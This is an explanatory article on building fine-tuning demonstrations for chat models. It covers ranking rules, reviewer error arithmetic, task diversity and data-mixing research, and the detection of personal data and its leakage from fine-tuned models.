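The Model Spec includes short examples, usually with one reply that complies and another that doesn't. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The complying reply starts on the plan, while the violating reply first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. The violating reply fails because it lectures the user, even though it may be accurate, harmless and well written.

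OpenAI gives several reasons for writing all this down instead of just telling models to be helpful and safe. One is that "helpful" and "safe" involve value judgements that people disagree on and that intelligence alone can't settle. Another is that written rules give people something specific to criticise. The October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025), also aims to protect the company from legal and reputational harm, which none of Apple's four criteria mentions.

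Some rules make up for a model's weaknesses and can later become unnecessary. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before giving the answer to a difficult calculation. This rule affected accuracy as well as layout, because a model that writes the answer first has no working to base it on. Newer models learn to show their working first through reinforcement learning. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests, based on the specification, to measure how well models follow the other rules.

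### One medical question, two replies

This invented example shows how much the ranking rule can matter. A user writes, "I took ibuprofen an hour ago and my back still hurts. Can I take paracetamol too?" A reviewer can accept one of two replies as the demonstration.

Reply A: "Yes, most adults can take both, because they work in different ways. The usual dose of paracetamol is one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours."

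Reply B: "I can't advise you on combining medicines. Please speak to a pharmacist or doctor."

Reply A answers the question correctly. But it doesn't mention that people with liver disease should ask first, or that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol. Reply B makes no false claims and is unlikely to cause an overdose, but it is no use to someone who wants to know whether to take a tablet. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer might score them like this:

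| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7 | 2 |
| Harmlessness | 5 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 7 |
| Presentation | 6 | 6 |

OpenAI's training rule puts helpfulness first, so the reviewer accepts A. Under OpenAI's evaluation rule, the reviewer accepts B. That rule has an exception for replies that are much more helpful and only slightly less safe, as A is, but the exception doesn't cover high-stakes subjects such as medical advice. The reviewer also accepts B under Meta's rule, because Meta classed medical advice as a risk category. Adding up the scores puts A ahead, by 24 to 22.

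B's 7 for harmlessness is debatable. The score covers only harm that the reply could cause directly. If the user gives up on getting an answer and takes too much ibuprofen, B's refusal has contributed to the harm, but the score leaves this out.

A demonstration writer can avoid this choice by writing a better reply: "Yes, most adults can take both. The usual dose of paracetamol is one or two 500 mg tablets, up to four times in 24 hours, at least four hours apart. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol too, so check the label first. If you have liver disease, ask a pharmacist before taking any. Get urgent help if your legs feel weak or numb, or you have trouble passing urine." This reply would do well under every rule in the table, though under Meta's guidelines the urgent warning might come first.

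Ranking rules therefore matter most for preference data, where annotators have to choose between replies a model has already written. For demonstrations, these rules matter mainly when no rewrite can satisfy both the user and the safety rules, as with the scam email.

### Checks before training

Even with good instructions, some annotators will misread them or make mistakes, so developers check replies before training on them. Touvron and colleagues found that data from different suppliers could produce models of very different quality, and concluded that even professional annotations need checking.

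Meta had a team of experienced content managers read the annotations. They approved a reply if it was consistent with the conversation so far, followed the prompt's instructions, had no writing errors and contained nothing on the list of forbidden content. They fixed small problems themselves, but if a reply needed major changes, they rejected it and explained what was wrong.

Meta had asked its annotators for truthful replies, but none of these four conditions mentions factual accuracy. Reviewers may have corrected false claims they noticed, though a reviewer who applied only these conditions could have approved a fluent, polite and relevant reply with a wrong date in it.

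*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* lists three kinds of check that Apple used: ratings by in-house annotators, model-based filters, and the removal of near-duplicates. The ratings add human judgement, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Model-based filters can check far more examples, but they repeat their mistakes across the whole dataset. Apple doesn't say what its filters measured for demonstrations or what score a reply needed to pass. Much of the research on automatic quality scores is about choosing small training sets.

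Apple used text embeddings to find near-duplicates. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so software can compare the embeddings and remove one text from any pair that is too similar. Removing near-duplicates matters because a flaw repeated in 20 versions of a reply counts about 20 times as much in training as it would in one.

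It is hard to decide how similar two prompts must be before one is deleted. "Can I take paracetamol with ibuprofen?" and "Can I take aspirin with ibuprofen?" differ by one word and would probably have very similar embeddings. Most adults can take paracetamol with ibuprofen but should generally avoid taking aspirin with it. A strict threshold could delete the example a model needs to learn the difference.

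### The arithmetic of review

Human review can lower the error rate even when reviewers miss some errors. Suppose annotators write 1,000 replies, and 100 of them (10%) contain an error. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors and never rejects a good reply. The reviewer removes 80 bad replies and accepts 920, of which 20 (about 2.2%) still contain an error.

Now a second reviewer, just as good and working independently, checks those 920. This reviewer catches 16 of the remaining 20 errors, which leaves 4 among 904 accepted replies, or about 0.4%. In general, if a share $e$ of replies contain errors and each of $k$ independent reviewers catches a share $c$ of the errors that reach them, the share of accepted replies that are wrong is

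$$\frac{e(1-c)^k}{(1-e)+e(1-c)^k}$$

At a rate of 2.2%, a set the size of Llama 2's 27,540 annotations would contain about 600 wrong replies. How much they would harm the model depends on what it learns from them.

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error, which is rarely true. The first reviewer has already removed the obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones tend to be hard for anyone with similar training to see. For example, two careful readers without medical knowledge may both miss a wrong dose, even though either would catch a misspelled drug name.

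Suppose 15 of the 100 errors are ones that neither reviewer could recognise. Each reviewer still catches 80 of the 100, all from the other 85. After the first review, 20 errors remain, including the 15 that neither reviewer can recognise. The second reviewer catches nearly all of the other 5, which leaves about 15 wrong replies among 915, or 1.7%, almost four times the rate that the formula predicts. A third reviewer of the same kind would hardly lower this rate, but a pharmacist might, as might a rule that every factual claim needs a source or a program that runs the code in a reply.

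Blind spots also make the problem hard to measure. Two reviewers can check the same 1,000 replies separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of errors. If each catches 80 errors and they have 64 in common, the estimate is $80 \times 80 / 64 = 100$, which is correct if the reviewers are independent. If neither can see 15 of those errors but each still catches 80, they would have about 75 in common, and the estimate would be 85 because it leaves out the 15 they both miss. Planting replies with known errors measures the catch rate better, provided that someone with the right expertise plants them.

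Reviewers also reject good replies by mistake. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, two reviews in a row reduce 900 good replies to about 812. The developer has paid for the other 88 but won't use them. They may not be a random sample, because unusual replies probably look wrong more often than ordinary ones. Letting reviewers correct replies, as Meta did, saves some of the good ones.

### How far people agree

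The arithmetic assumes that every reply is either right or wrong. That works for facts such as a date or a dose, but less well for helpfulness or tone, where reasonable people can disagree.

Ouyang and colleagues considered the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators quite high for a task as complex as comparing replies. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed with each other at the same rate. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time in the 2022 project. Apple's 2025 technical report found that graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of a sample of its preference data, mostly where prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. The graders also tended to disagree when they had trouble judging how helpful the replies were.

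An agreement rate of 73% doesn't mean that the annotators were wrong 27% of the time. Two people choosing between two replies by coin toss would agree half the time. If each independently chose the more popular reply 84% of the time, they would agree about 73% of the time. The rate also depends on how different the replies are. Touvron and colleagues report that people agreed more when one reply was clearly better than when the two were close.

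These figures all measure agreement about preferences between replies, not about written demonstrations. Two annotators who answer the same prompt will almost never write the same words, and both replies may be excellent. A comparable figure for demonstrations would show how often two reviewers, working separately, made the same decision to accept or reject a reply. Neither Apple nor Meta has published one. The closest is Meta's entry test, in which candidates graded and ranked replies across 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26.

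## How are demonstrations spread over many tasks, and does it matter?

A dataset can prepare a model badly if it covers too few tasks, even when every reply passes its checks. Ten thousand flawless summaries would give a model no practice at writing a poem or answering a question about tax. Most experiments find that training on a wide range of tasks helps a model follow instructions it wasn't trained on, provided the range includes the kinds of task users bring. Results are more mixed on whether it is better to add new prompts or more replies to the same prompts.

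### Five kinds of diversity

Take the prompt "Summarise this article about coral reefs." Another demonstration can differ from it in at least five ways:

| What changes | The other prompt |
|---|---|
| Task type | "Write a quiz about this article on coral reefs." |
| Topic | "Summarise this article about interest rates." |
| Wording | "coral reef article below, what's the gist?" |
| Language | "Résume cet article sur les récifs coralliens." |
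| Number of turns | After reading the summary, the user adds "Now cut it to one sentence." |

A dataset can be diverse in one way and uniform in another. Aya covers 65 languages, but every example is a single prompt and reply. InstructGPT's data covered many types of task, but more than 96% of it was in English. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. Its pretraining data probably contained plenty of both.

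### Planning the range

One way to spread demonstrations over many tasks is to list task types and set a quota for each, such as 2,000 summaries and 500 translations. Quotas guarantee some examples of rare but important tasks, though nobody writes demonstrations for a task missing from the list.

Real user requests avoid this problem, but they come only from people who already use the model and cover only things it can already do. This is why OpenAI had to ask annotators to write its first prompts.

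Developers can also let annotators invent tasks freely, as OpenAI did for its "plain" prompts. This is quick, though annotators may keep writing the kinds of tasks that come to mind first. Most developers combine these methods. Apple aimed for a range of tasks that covered its Apple Intelligence features.

### What InstructGPT's customers asked for

OpenAI's annotators sorted customers' prompts by use:

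| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails and other new text) | 45.6% |
| Open questions (the model supplies the facts) | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed questions (the prompt supplies the facts) | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

These figures describe customers' prompts in the reward model's training data, not the demonstrations. Annotators wrote most of the SFT prompts, so the mix of tasks in the demonstrations may have been quite different.

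The table helps to explain an experiment on two public collections, FLAN and T0. Both consist of datasets from language-processing research, with an instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and compared the resulting models with their SFT baseline, trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations. They tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training.

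*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* describes the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the baseline. The gap looks larger in direct comparisons, where the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time against the baseline and the T0 model won 26.8%. The finished InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%, but it had also been trained on preferences, so the comparison with the baseline is the better test of the demonstrations.

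Ouyang and colleagues blame the choice of tasks. Researchers tend to build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' use, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. A collection could include a thousand classification tasks, on film reviews, court rulings and tweets, and still contain no reply longer than a few words. The experiment doesn't prove that task choice was the whole cause, because the replies also came from different sources and OpenAI's own annotators judged the results.

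InstructGPT had the opposite weakness. Reinforcement learning made it worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some pretraining text back in greatly reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### Measuring diversity

Counting prompts by category, as OpenAI did, is simple, but a category like "generation" covers both a limerick and a grant application. Tags give more detail because one prompt can have several. A request for a polite French email declining a wedding invitation might be tagged "email", "French", "politeness" and "wedding". In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a model to tag open datasets, which produced about 6,600 tags. They then selected 6,000 examples with many different tags, and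 the models they trained on these outscored open models trained on much larger sets. They also selected for complexity, so the result can't be attributed to diversity alone.

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, allow a measure without categories. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two prompts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

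Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that represent two examples. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. A developer can use it to decide whether to add a candidate example to the dataset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes ranking candidates by how informative they are, then going down the ranking and skipping any that is too similar to one already chosen.

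Another approach is to ask how well a selection represents the full pool. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, score a selection $A$ from a pool $V$ by

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

This score adds up each pool prompt's similarity to the most similar prompt in the selection. Suppose a pool has nine requests for summaries, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and one request for a poem, with a similarity of 0.1 to the rest. Choosing two summaries gives $2 + 7 \times 0.9 + 0.1 = 8.4$. Choosing one summary and the poem gives $1 + 8 \times 0.9 + 1 = 9.2$, so the mixed pair scores higher. The score can't show whether a task is missing from the pool altogether.

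Researchers still disagree about how best to measure data diversity. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the distances between examples with how densely they are clustered, and finds that it tracks model performance better than earlier measures. The tests covered only two base models and general chat benchmarks.

### How many different instructions are enough?

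Real instructions are hard to count, because it is unclear whether "summarise" and "shorten" are one task or two. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided the problem with an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing letters. The rule "iss → art", for example, turns "mississippi" into "martissippi".

Researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples each, varying only the number of rules the examples covered. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite having thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change occurred abruptly at around 400 rules.

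Having many rules wasn't enough if they were all of one kind. When every rule involved strings of repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", the models scored zero on rules with less repetition. Adding rules with repeating patterns, such as "abcabc", didn't help. The models could handle less restricted rules only after the researchers also added mirrored patterns, such as "abccba", and even then they needed more than 500 rules. The experiment shows, in a controlled setting, the same problem as FLAN and T0, whose many tasks covered only a narrow part of what users want.

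How evenly examples were spread across rules mattered mainly near the threshold. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply if most of the examples covered only a few rules, because the model was trained on too few examples of the others. With 10,000 or more rules, an uneven spread did little harm. This is encouraging for real datasets, where some tasks are always far more common than others.

The thresholds don't carry over to chat assistants, which start from a base model already trained on a vast range of text, but the pattern may. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. With few different instructions in its training data, the model succeeded only when the sentence needed no change. Its results improved with more instructions.

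### Tests with ordinary instructions

The same researchers moved to realistic data in *ONLY-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024). They fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model on different mixes of coding examples and Alpaca, Stanford's set of general instructions, and tested it on programming problems.

| Coding examples | General examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
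| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

A small share of general instructions helped even though every test problem was about code, but a larger share removed nearly all of the gain. The best mix of 20,000 examples beat 75,000 coding examples by only 0.7 points, which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion.

In a second experiment, they trained a general model on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems. With 20,000 examples, half from UltraInteract and half from a broader collection called OpenOrca, the model averaged 44.9 across many tests. With 80,000 examples from UltraInteract alone, it averaged only 41.7. The mixed set's lead depended on one test of precise instruction following. Without that test, the model trained on the 80,000 UltraInteract examples was ahead, with 51.6 against 49.0. A broader range of tasks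 therefore made up for a smaller dataset in following instructions, but not in the other skills. LIMA also tested the effect of variety, by comparing varied Stack Exchange questions with uniform wikiHow ones.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, compared different kinds of diversity while holding dataset size fixed. They started with 117,000 prompts and had one model rewrite all the replies so that quality would vary less. They built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples with more or fewer topics, tags or distinct tokens, and trained Llama 2 7B on each. The model that rewrote the replies also judged the results, on a scale where 50 meant a tie with a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

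According to the fitted trend, at 10,000 examples, going from the fewest topics to the most among the prompts raised the score by about 2.4 points, and going from the fewest tags to the most raised it by about 4.9. A wider range of tokens in the prompts lowered the score by 5.5, but a wider range in the replies raised it by 5.4, and by about 10 at 30,000 examples. One plausible reason for the difference is that the loss is computed only on reply tokens. But replies with a wider vocabulary may also be longer, and model judges often give longer replies higher scores, so the size of the reply effect is uncertain.

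### When quality and diversity conflict

Choosing only the highest-rated examples tends to narrow the range of tasks. Human or model raters may well score a full explanation of photosynthesis above a correct one-word classification, so whole types of task can drop out of the dataset.

Bukharin and colleagues measured this with a method called QDIT (Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning). It builds a dataset one example at a time, each time adding the example $a$ with the highest value of

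$$(1-\alpha)\,d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the example's quality score, $d(a \mid A)$ is how much it would add to the diversity score of the current selection $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between quality and diversity. Only quality counts at $\alpha = 1$ and only diversity at $\alpha = 0$.

In the QDIT study, researchers selected small subsets of five datasets in three ways (at random, by quality alone, and with QDIT) and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset. Averaged across the datasets, reward-model scores were 1.5% higher with QDIT than with selection by quality alone. On the 10% of test prompts where the models did worst, scores were 5.2% higher, while the best results barely changed.

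One example, a test prompt requesting help with making a short video, suggests why. The QDIT set contained a similar request, about a video on nutrition, and the model trained on that set gave useful suggestions. The closest prompt in the quality-only set had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that set only repeated the user's requirements.

The results for Databricks' Dolly dataset put the gain in proportion. These are worst-case scores for models trained on 1,000 of its 15,000 examples:

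| Selection | Reward model's score | Score from a model judge (1 is a tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.47 | 0.63 |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 0.68 |
| QDIT | 2.23 | 0.74 |

Quality made far more difference than diversity when measured by the reward model's scores, but the two mattered about equally when measured by the judge's. The first result may be biased toward quality, because Bukharin and colleagues apparently used the same reward model to choose the examples. On Alpaca, selecting by quality alone lowered the judge's worst-case score from 0.93 to 0.87, and QDIT brought it back to 0.92. Selecting for only quality or only diversity did badly, so a developer who filters for quality should check which tasks the filter has removed.

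### More prompts, or more replies to each?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect one reply to each of many prompts or several replies to each of fewer. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of 48,000 replies: 24,000 prompts with two replies each, 16,000 with three, and 12,000 with four. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on each set with SFT, the average reward score rose with the number of replies per prompt, from 54.6 to 55.5 to 56.1.

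This result gives little guidance on paying people to write demonstrations. Song and colleagues used existing replies and added model-written ones, and a reward model ranked the replies in place of human annotators. SFT used only the top-ranked reply to each prompt. The best of four replies is usually better than the best of two, so the extra replies improved the quality of the demonstrations without adding variety. If people had written all 48,000 replies, the developer with 12,000 prompts would have discarded 36,000.

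Later studies trained on several replies to each prompt, all written by models:

- *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) fitted a regression to results from seven maths and coding datasets. Increasing the number of prompts had nearly twice the effect of increasing the replies per prompt (4.8 against 2.6, on a standardised scale). But the total size of the datasets also grew, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, and seven points are very few for a regression.
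- Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, kept the total fixed and compared a full pool of about 2,000 questions with a half and a quarter of it. In physics, the full pool was best at every budget. In maths, it was no better than the quarter at small budgets but pulled ahead at large ones. New questions that a model derived from the existing ones were less useful than extra replies.
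- Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found almost no difference in maths between 500 prompts with 128 attempted solutions each and 16,000 prompts with four each. They kept only the correct solutions for training.

Guo and colleagues and Yu and colleagues reach different answers for large budgets, perhaps because their models had to learn different things. Yu and colleagues argue that their models were mainly learning to reason in long, organised steps, and 500 problems may be enough to demonstrate this kind of reasoning. Consistent with this, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small set of reasoning examples worked better than a single pass over a large one. Guo and colleagues used subject questions, which may depend more on particular facts and methods. Extra replies to a question already in the dataset are unlikely to supply these.

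Each of the three studies covered only one or two subjects, so they don't show that 500 prompts would be enough for a general assistant. Writing a second answer to a prompt also takes about as long as answering a new one, so unless prompts are scarce, the evidence on task range favours the new prompt.

### Tuning the mixture

A developer with data for many tasks has to decide how much of each to use. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* treats this as an optimisation problem. Each component of the data, such as maths or tool use, has a weight $w_i$, its share of the mixture. Apple changes one weight at a time, $w_i \rightarrow w_i \pm \Delta w_i$, trains a model on the new mixture and measures how benchmark scores change.

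Suppose maths makes up 20% of the data. Apple might train one model with 15% and another with 25%, and move towards whichever scores better. If neither change makes much difference, maths is a candidate for removal. Testing ten components this way takes 20 training runs per round. Apple reports that it identified the best mixture and the least useful components by running many such experiments, but it doesn't publish the weights or the size of the gain.

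Changing one weight at a time can miss how components work together. If two sets of summaries teach the model the same thing, removing either one does no harm, so both look useless, but removing both could leave the model unable to summarise well. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to account for this by modelling how each domain's effect depends on the amount of data and on the other domains, then calculating the best weights for a given budget.

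With either method, what counts as useful depends on the benchmarks. If none of them includes writing a wedding speech, a developer can delete every wedding speech from the data and see no drop in the scores.

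## How is personal data kept out of demonstrations?

Real users' prompts show developers which tasks to cover, but they can also contain names, home addresses and medical histories. This is personal data, meaning information that identifies a living person or can be linked to one. Developers try to keep it out by giving annotators rules about what to write, running software that looks for identifying details, and having people check examples. None of these methods catches everything. In one set of tests, a leading detector found nearly every email address but fewer than half of the street addresses. A fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce personal data the checks miss.

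### How it gets in

Users put personal data in prompts because the task needs it. Someone who wants help with a complaint to an airline may type in a booking number and an address. Users also paste in documents to summarise or rewrite, and one CV or doctor's letter can hold a dozen identifying details. Annotators can add their own personal data too, because an annotator who has to invent a request for a cover letter may find it easiest to use their real job history.

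Any of these people may also share personal information about somebody else. For example, a user might name a colleague when asking how to support them through a divorce, even though the colleague never agreed to share that information.

Demonstrations can still identify people after their names are deleted. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) distinguish direct identifiers, such as a passport number, from indirect ones, such as a date and place of birth, which may identify someone only in combination. For example, "the only vet on the island, recently widowed" contains no name, but every islander would know who it described.

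### Real and invented details

Many good demonstrations need realistic details, such as the address in a letter to a landlord. A model can repeat "Flat 3, 18 Marlow Road" without harm if the annotator made it up and nobody lives there, but if the annotator's sister lives there, a stranger could turn up at her door. A detector can't distinguish the two cases from the text alone.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector of personal data. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), it should ignore placeholders such as sample passwords, though it sometimes flags them by mistake. Most of the tests in the model card, however, used realistic invented personal details, and flagging one counted as a success.

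The annotator is often the only person who knows whether a detail is real, so personal data is easiest to deal with while the demonstration is being written. A developer can tell annotators to use email addresses at example.com and phone numbers reserved for fiction, which a program can recognise as safe.

### What developers disclose

Ouyang and colleagues filtered the prompts in InstructGPT's training split for personal data, so that the model wouldn't learn sensitive details about customers. They also divided the data by user ID, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data. This division doesn't remove personal data from training, but it makes the test fairer, because the model can't score well on a customer's prompts by having memorised details from that customer's other prompts.

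Apple says it takes steps to verify that its demonstrations contain no personal data. It also says it doesn't train on data users store with it. Meta included none of its users' data in Llama 2's training sets, but its annotators could still have written about themselves or people they knew.

None of the three companies says how its checks worked, how many examples they removed or how many they missed. The best evidence on error rates comes from tests of detectors that anyone can download.

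### Patterns and trained detectors

The simplest detectors look for fixed patterns, such as the characters, @ sign and domain that make up an email address. This works less well for numbers, since nine digits could be a tax number or a part number. Hsu and Berlin note in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) that hand-written rules can flag too much and adapt poorly to new kinds of text.

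Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, combines pattern matching with a small language-processing model. *REDACT* (2026) reports that Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details in a multilingual benchmark, while two general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%.

Privacy Filter is a trained detector, which labels each token using the words around it. On a large synthetic benchmark it found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal data. This share is called recall. De Bourcy and colleagues then tested it on short texts, with or without a clue to what the detail was, such as "This is my home landline number". Recall was much lower for some kinds of detail:

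| Kind of detail | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% | 97% |
| Person's name | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% | 57% |
| Private date | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Password or key | 36% | 71% | 42% |
| Street address | 21% | 41% | 37% |

These were deliberately hard cases, but pasted documents contain similar ones. For example, an email signature often includes an address and phone number with no explanation.

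Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the same detector on 32 benchmarks and got much lower scores for names. Uppala used F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names. Low precision is much of the reason for the low scores. On a set of medical questions, the detector had 82% recall but 32% precision. That benchmark counts only details about the person asking as personal data, so flagging a named relative was an error, though a developer who wants to protect third parties would want that name flagged.

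Benchmarks also differ in how much evidence they require before text counts as personal data. One labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When Hsu and Berlin had a model relabel that benchmark under a definition that required context, 59% to 86% of the positive examples in five categories lost their label. A published recall figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the benchmark used.

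Privacy Filter's performance also depends on the language. Uppala found that it almost completely failed to identify names in Ukrainian and Persian, with F1 scores of 0.03 and 0.04. De Bourcy and colleagues, however, reported a recall of 89% for Russian and 86% for Arabic on synthetic personal data. Uppala's texts were more like encyclopedia articles and probably named many public figures, whom Privacy Filter is designed to ignore. The low scores may therefore exaggerate how badly it would do on private conversations in those languages.

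### What detectors miss in dialogue

Most detectors of personal data are trained on documents, but demonstrations are conversations. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) presents 147 invented conversations in each of 11 languages, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and police reports, with 19 kinds of personal detail marked. Of about 10,000 details in the English conversations, only 8% were email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses or other codes. Nearly three-quarters were names, relationships, organisations, jobs, dates and times, and pattern matching is little use for finding most of these.

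Roller and colleagues trained a detector on the invented conversations and tested it on ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, five in English and five in German. When partial matches counted and the kind of detail was ignored, F1 was about 95 out of 100 on the invented conversations in those two languages and about 85 on the real calls. When the detector also had to name the right kind of detail, F1 on the real calls was 74. Naming the right kind matters less for filtering, because a developer who removes everything flagged will remove a postcode even if the detector mistakes it for an account number.

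Ten calls are a small sample, but the drop has plausible explanations. People on the phone hesitate and digress, and some of their phone numbers and postcodes were in formats that the invented data didn't include. A conversation can also separate a detail from the words that explain it. In another of OpenAI's tests, a user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Privacy Filter's recall fell as the gap between the two grew.

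Even a perfect score on *DialogPII* wouldn't mean that a conversation was anonymous, because the benchmark's labels only partly cover indirect identifiers. Roller and colleagues left many out because annotators would have struggled to mark them consistently.

### Human review and replacement

A human reviewer can notice that a description such as "the widowed vet" might identify someone, which pattern matching would miss. Reviewers still need local knowledge. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) argues that annotators need guidelines for each country, since Polish passport numbers and licence plates, for example, have different formats from foreign ones. Review also exposes personal data to the reviewer, who has to read it.

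When a detector or reviewer finds personal data, the developer can delete the example, blank out the detail or replace it with an invented one. Deleting the example is safest, but it would remove letters, forms and CVs more often than poems, which would narrow the range of tasks. Blanking out the detail keeps the example but can teach the model to write "[NAME]" in its replies.

Replacement avoids both problems if it is consistent. If "Maria" becomes "Elena" in the prompt, she has to be Elena in the reply too, and her home town may have to change along with her address. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that does this for prompts before they reach a chatbot. In a test on 1,124 queries, it let none of the labelled personal details through, but with a sample of that size the true failure rate could still be as high as about one query in 375.

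### How many examples slip through?

Suppose that 2% of 30,000 demonstrations, or 600, contain personal data. If a detector finds 95% of them, it catches 570 and leaves 30.

This assumes one detail per example. If each of the 600 contains five, and the detector has an independent 95% chance of finding each, it finds all five in about 77% of examples ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). Blanking out only what the detector flags would then leave at least one real detail in about 136 examples, while deleting every example with a flag would remove almost all 600. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again.

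Whether 95% is good enough depends on how easily someone could trace a leaked detail to a person. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that accepted 95% for sensitive health information. The same paper calculates that, under one set of assumptions, the rate must be 97.6% for search queries that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has to anonymise under EU law. At that rate, 14 of the 600 examples would remain.

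Personal details that removal misses matter more in demonstrations than in pretraining data. A phone number in pretraining text may appear once among trillions of tokens. If 30 of 30,000 demonstrations still contain personal details, a model trained for 16 epochs, as InstructGPT was, trains on each of those examples 16 times, and each pass can make the exact wording more probable. Masking the prompt in the training loss should help with details that appear only there, but it can't help when the annotator repeats them in the reply, as is often necessary when rewriting a letter.

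### What a fine-tuned model can reproduce

Models can reproduce their fine-tuning data closely. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose supervised fine-tuning data are public, and found that many were near-copies of training examples. Comparing embeddings revealed at least ten times as many near-copies as comparing the text character by character. They also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 78% on school maths, against 74% with the original data, but did worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

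The tenfold figure doesn't apply to personal data. Barbero and colleagues counted a maths question as memorised even if some answer options had changed, which makes sense if the worry is that a competitor will copy the data. But a phone number with two wrong digits doesn't reach the right person, so exact matching is the better test for privacy.

Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, so anything an attacker recovered must have come from fine-tuning or guesswork. Attackers who knew a little about a person, such as their symptoms, could be substantially more successful at recovering that person's details. The attack requires access to the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't see.

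Results from real records are less clear. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input, never in the plan. In one test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, although the number of different names stayed at 15. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the count of correct names fell from 83 to 48. The base models had presumably never seen these records, so their correct answers were probably guesses at common names. If so, a count of "extracted" names overstates what fine-tuning leaked. How far the results apply to SFT with masked prompts depends on whether the loss included the input.

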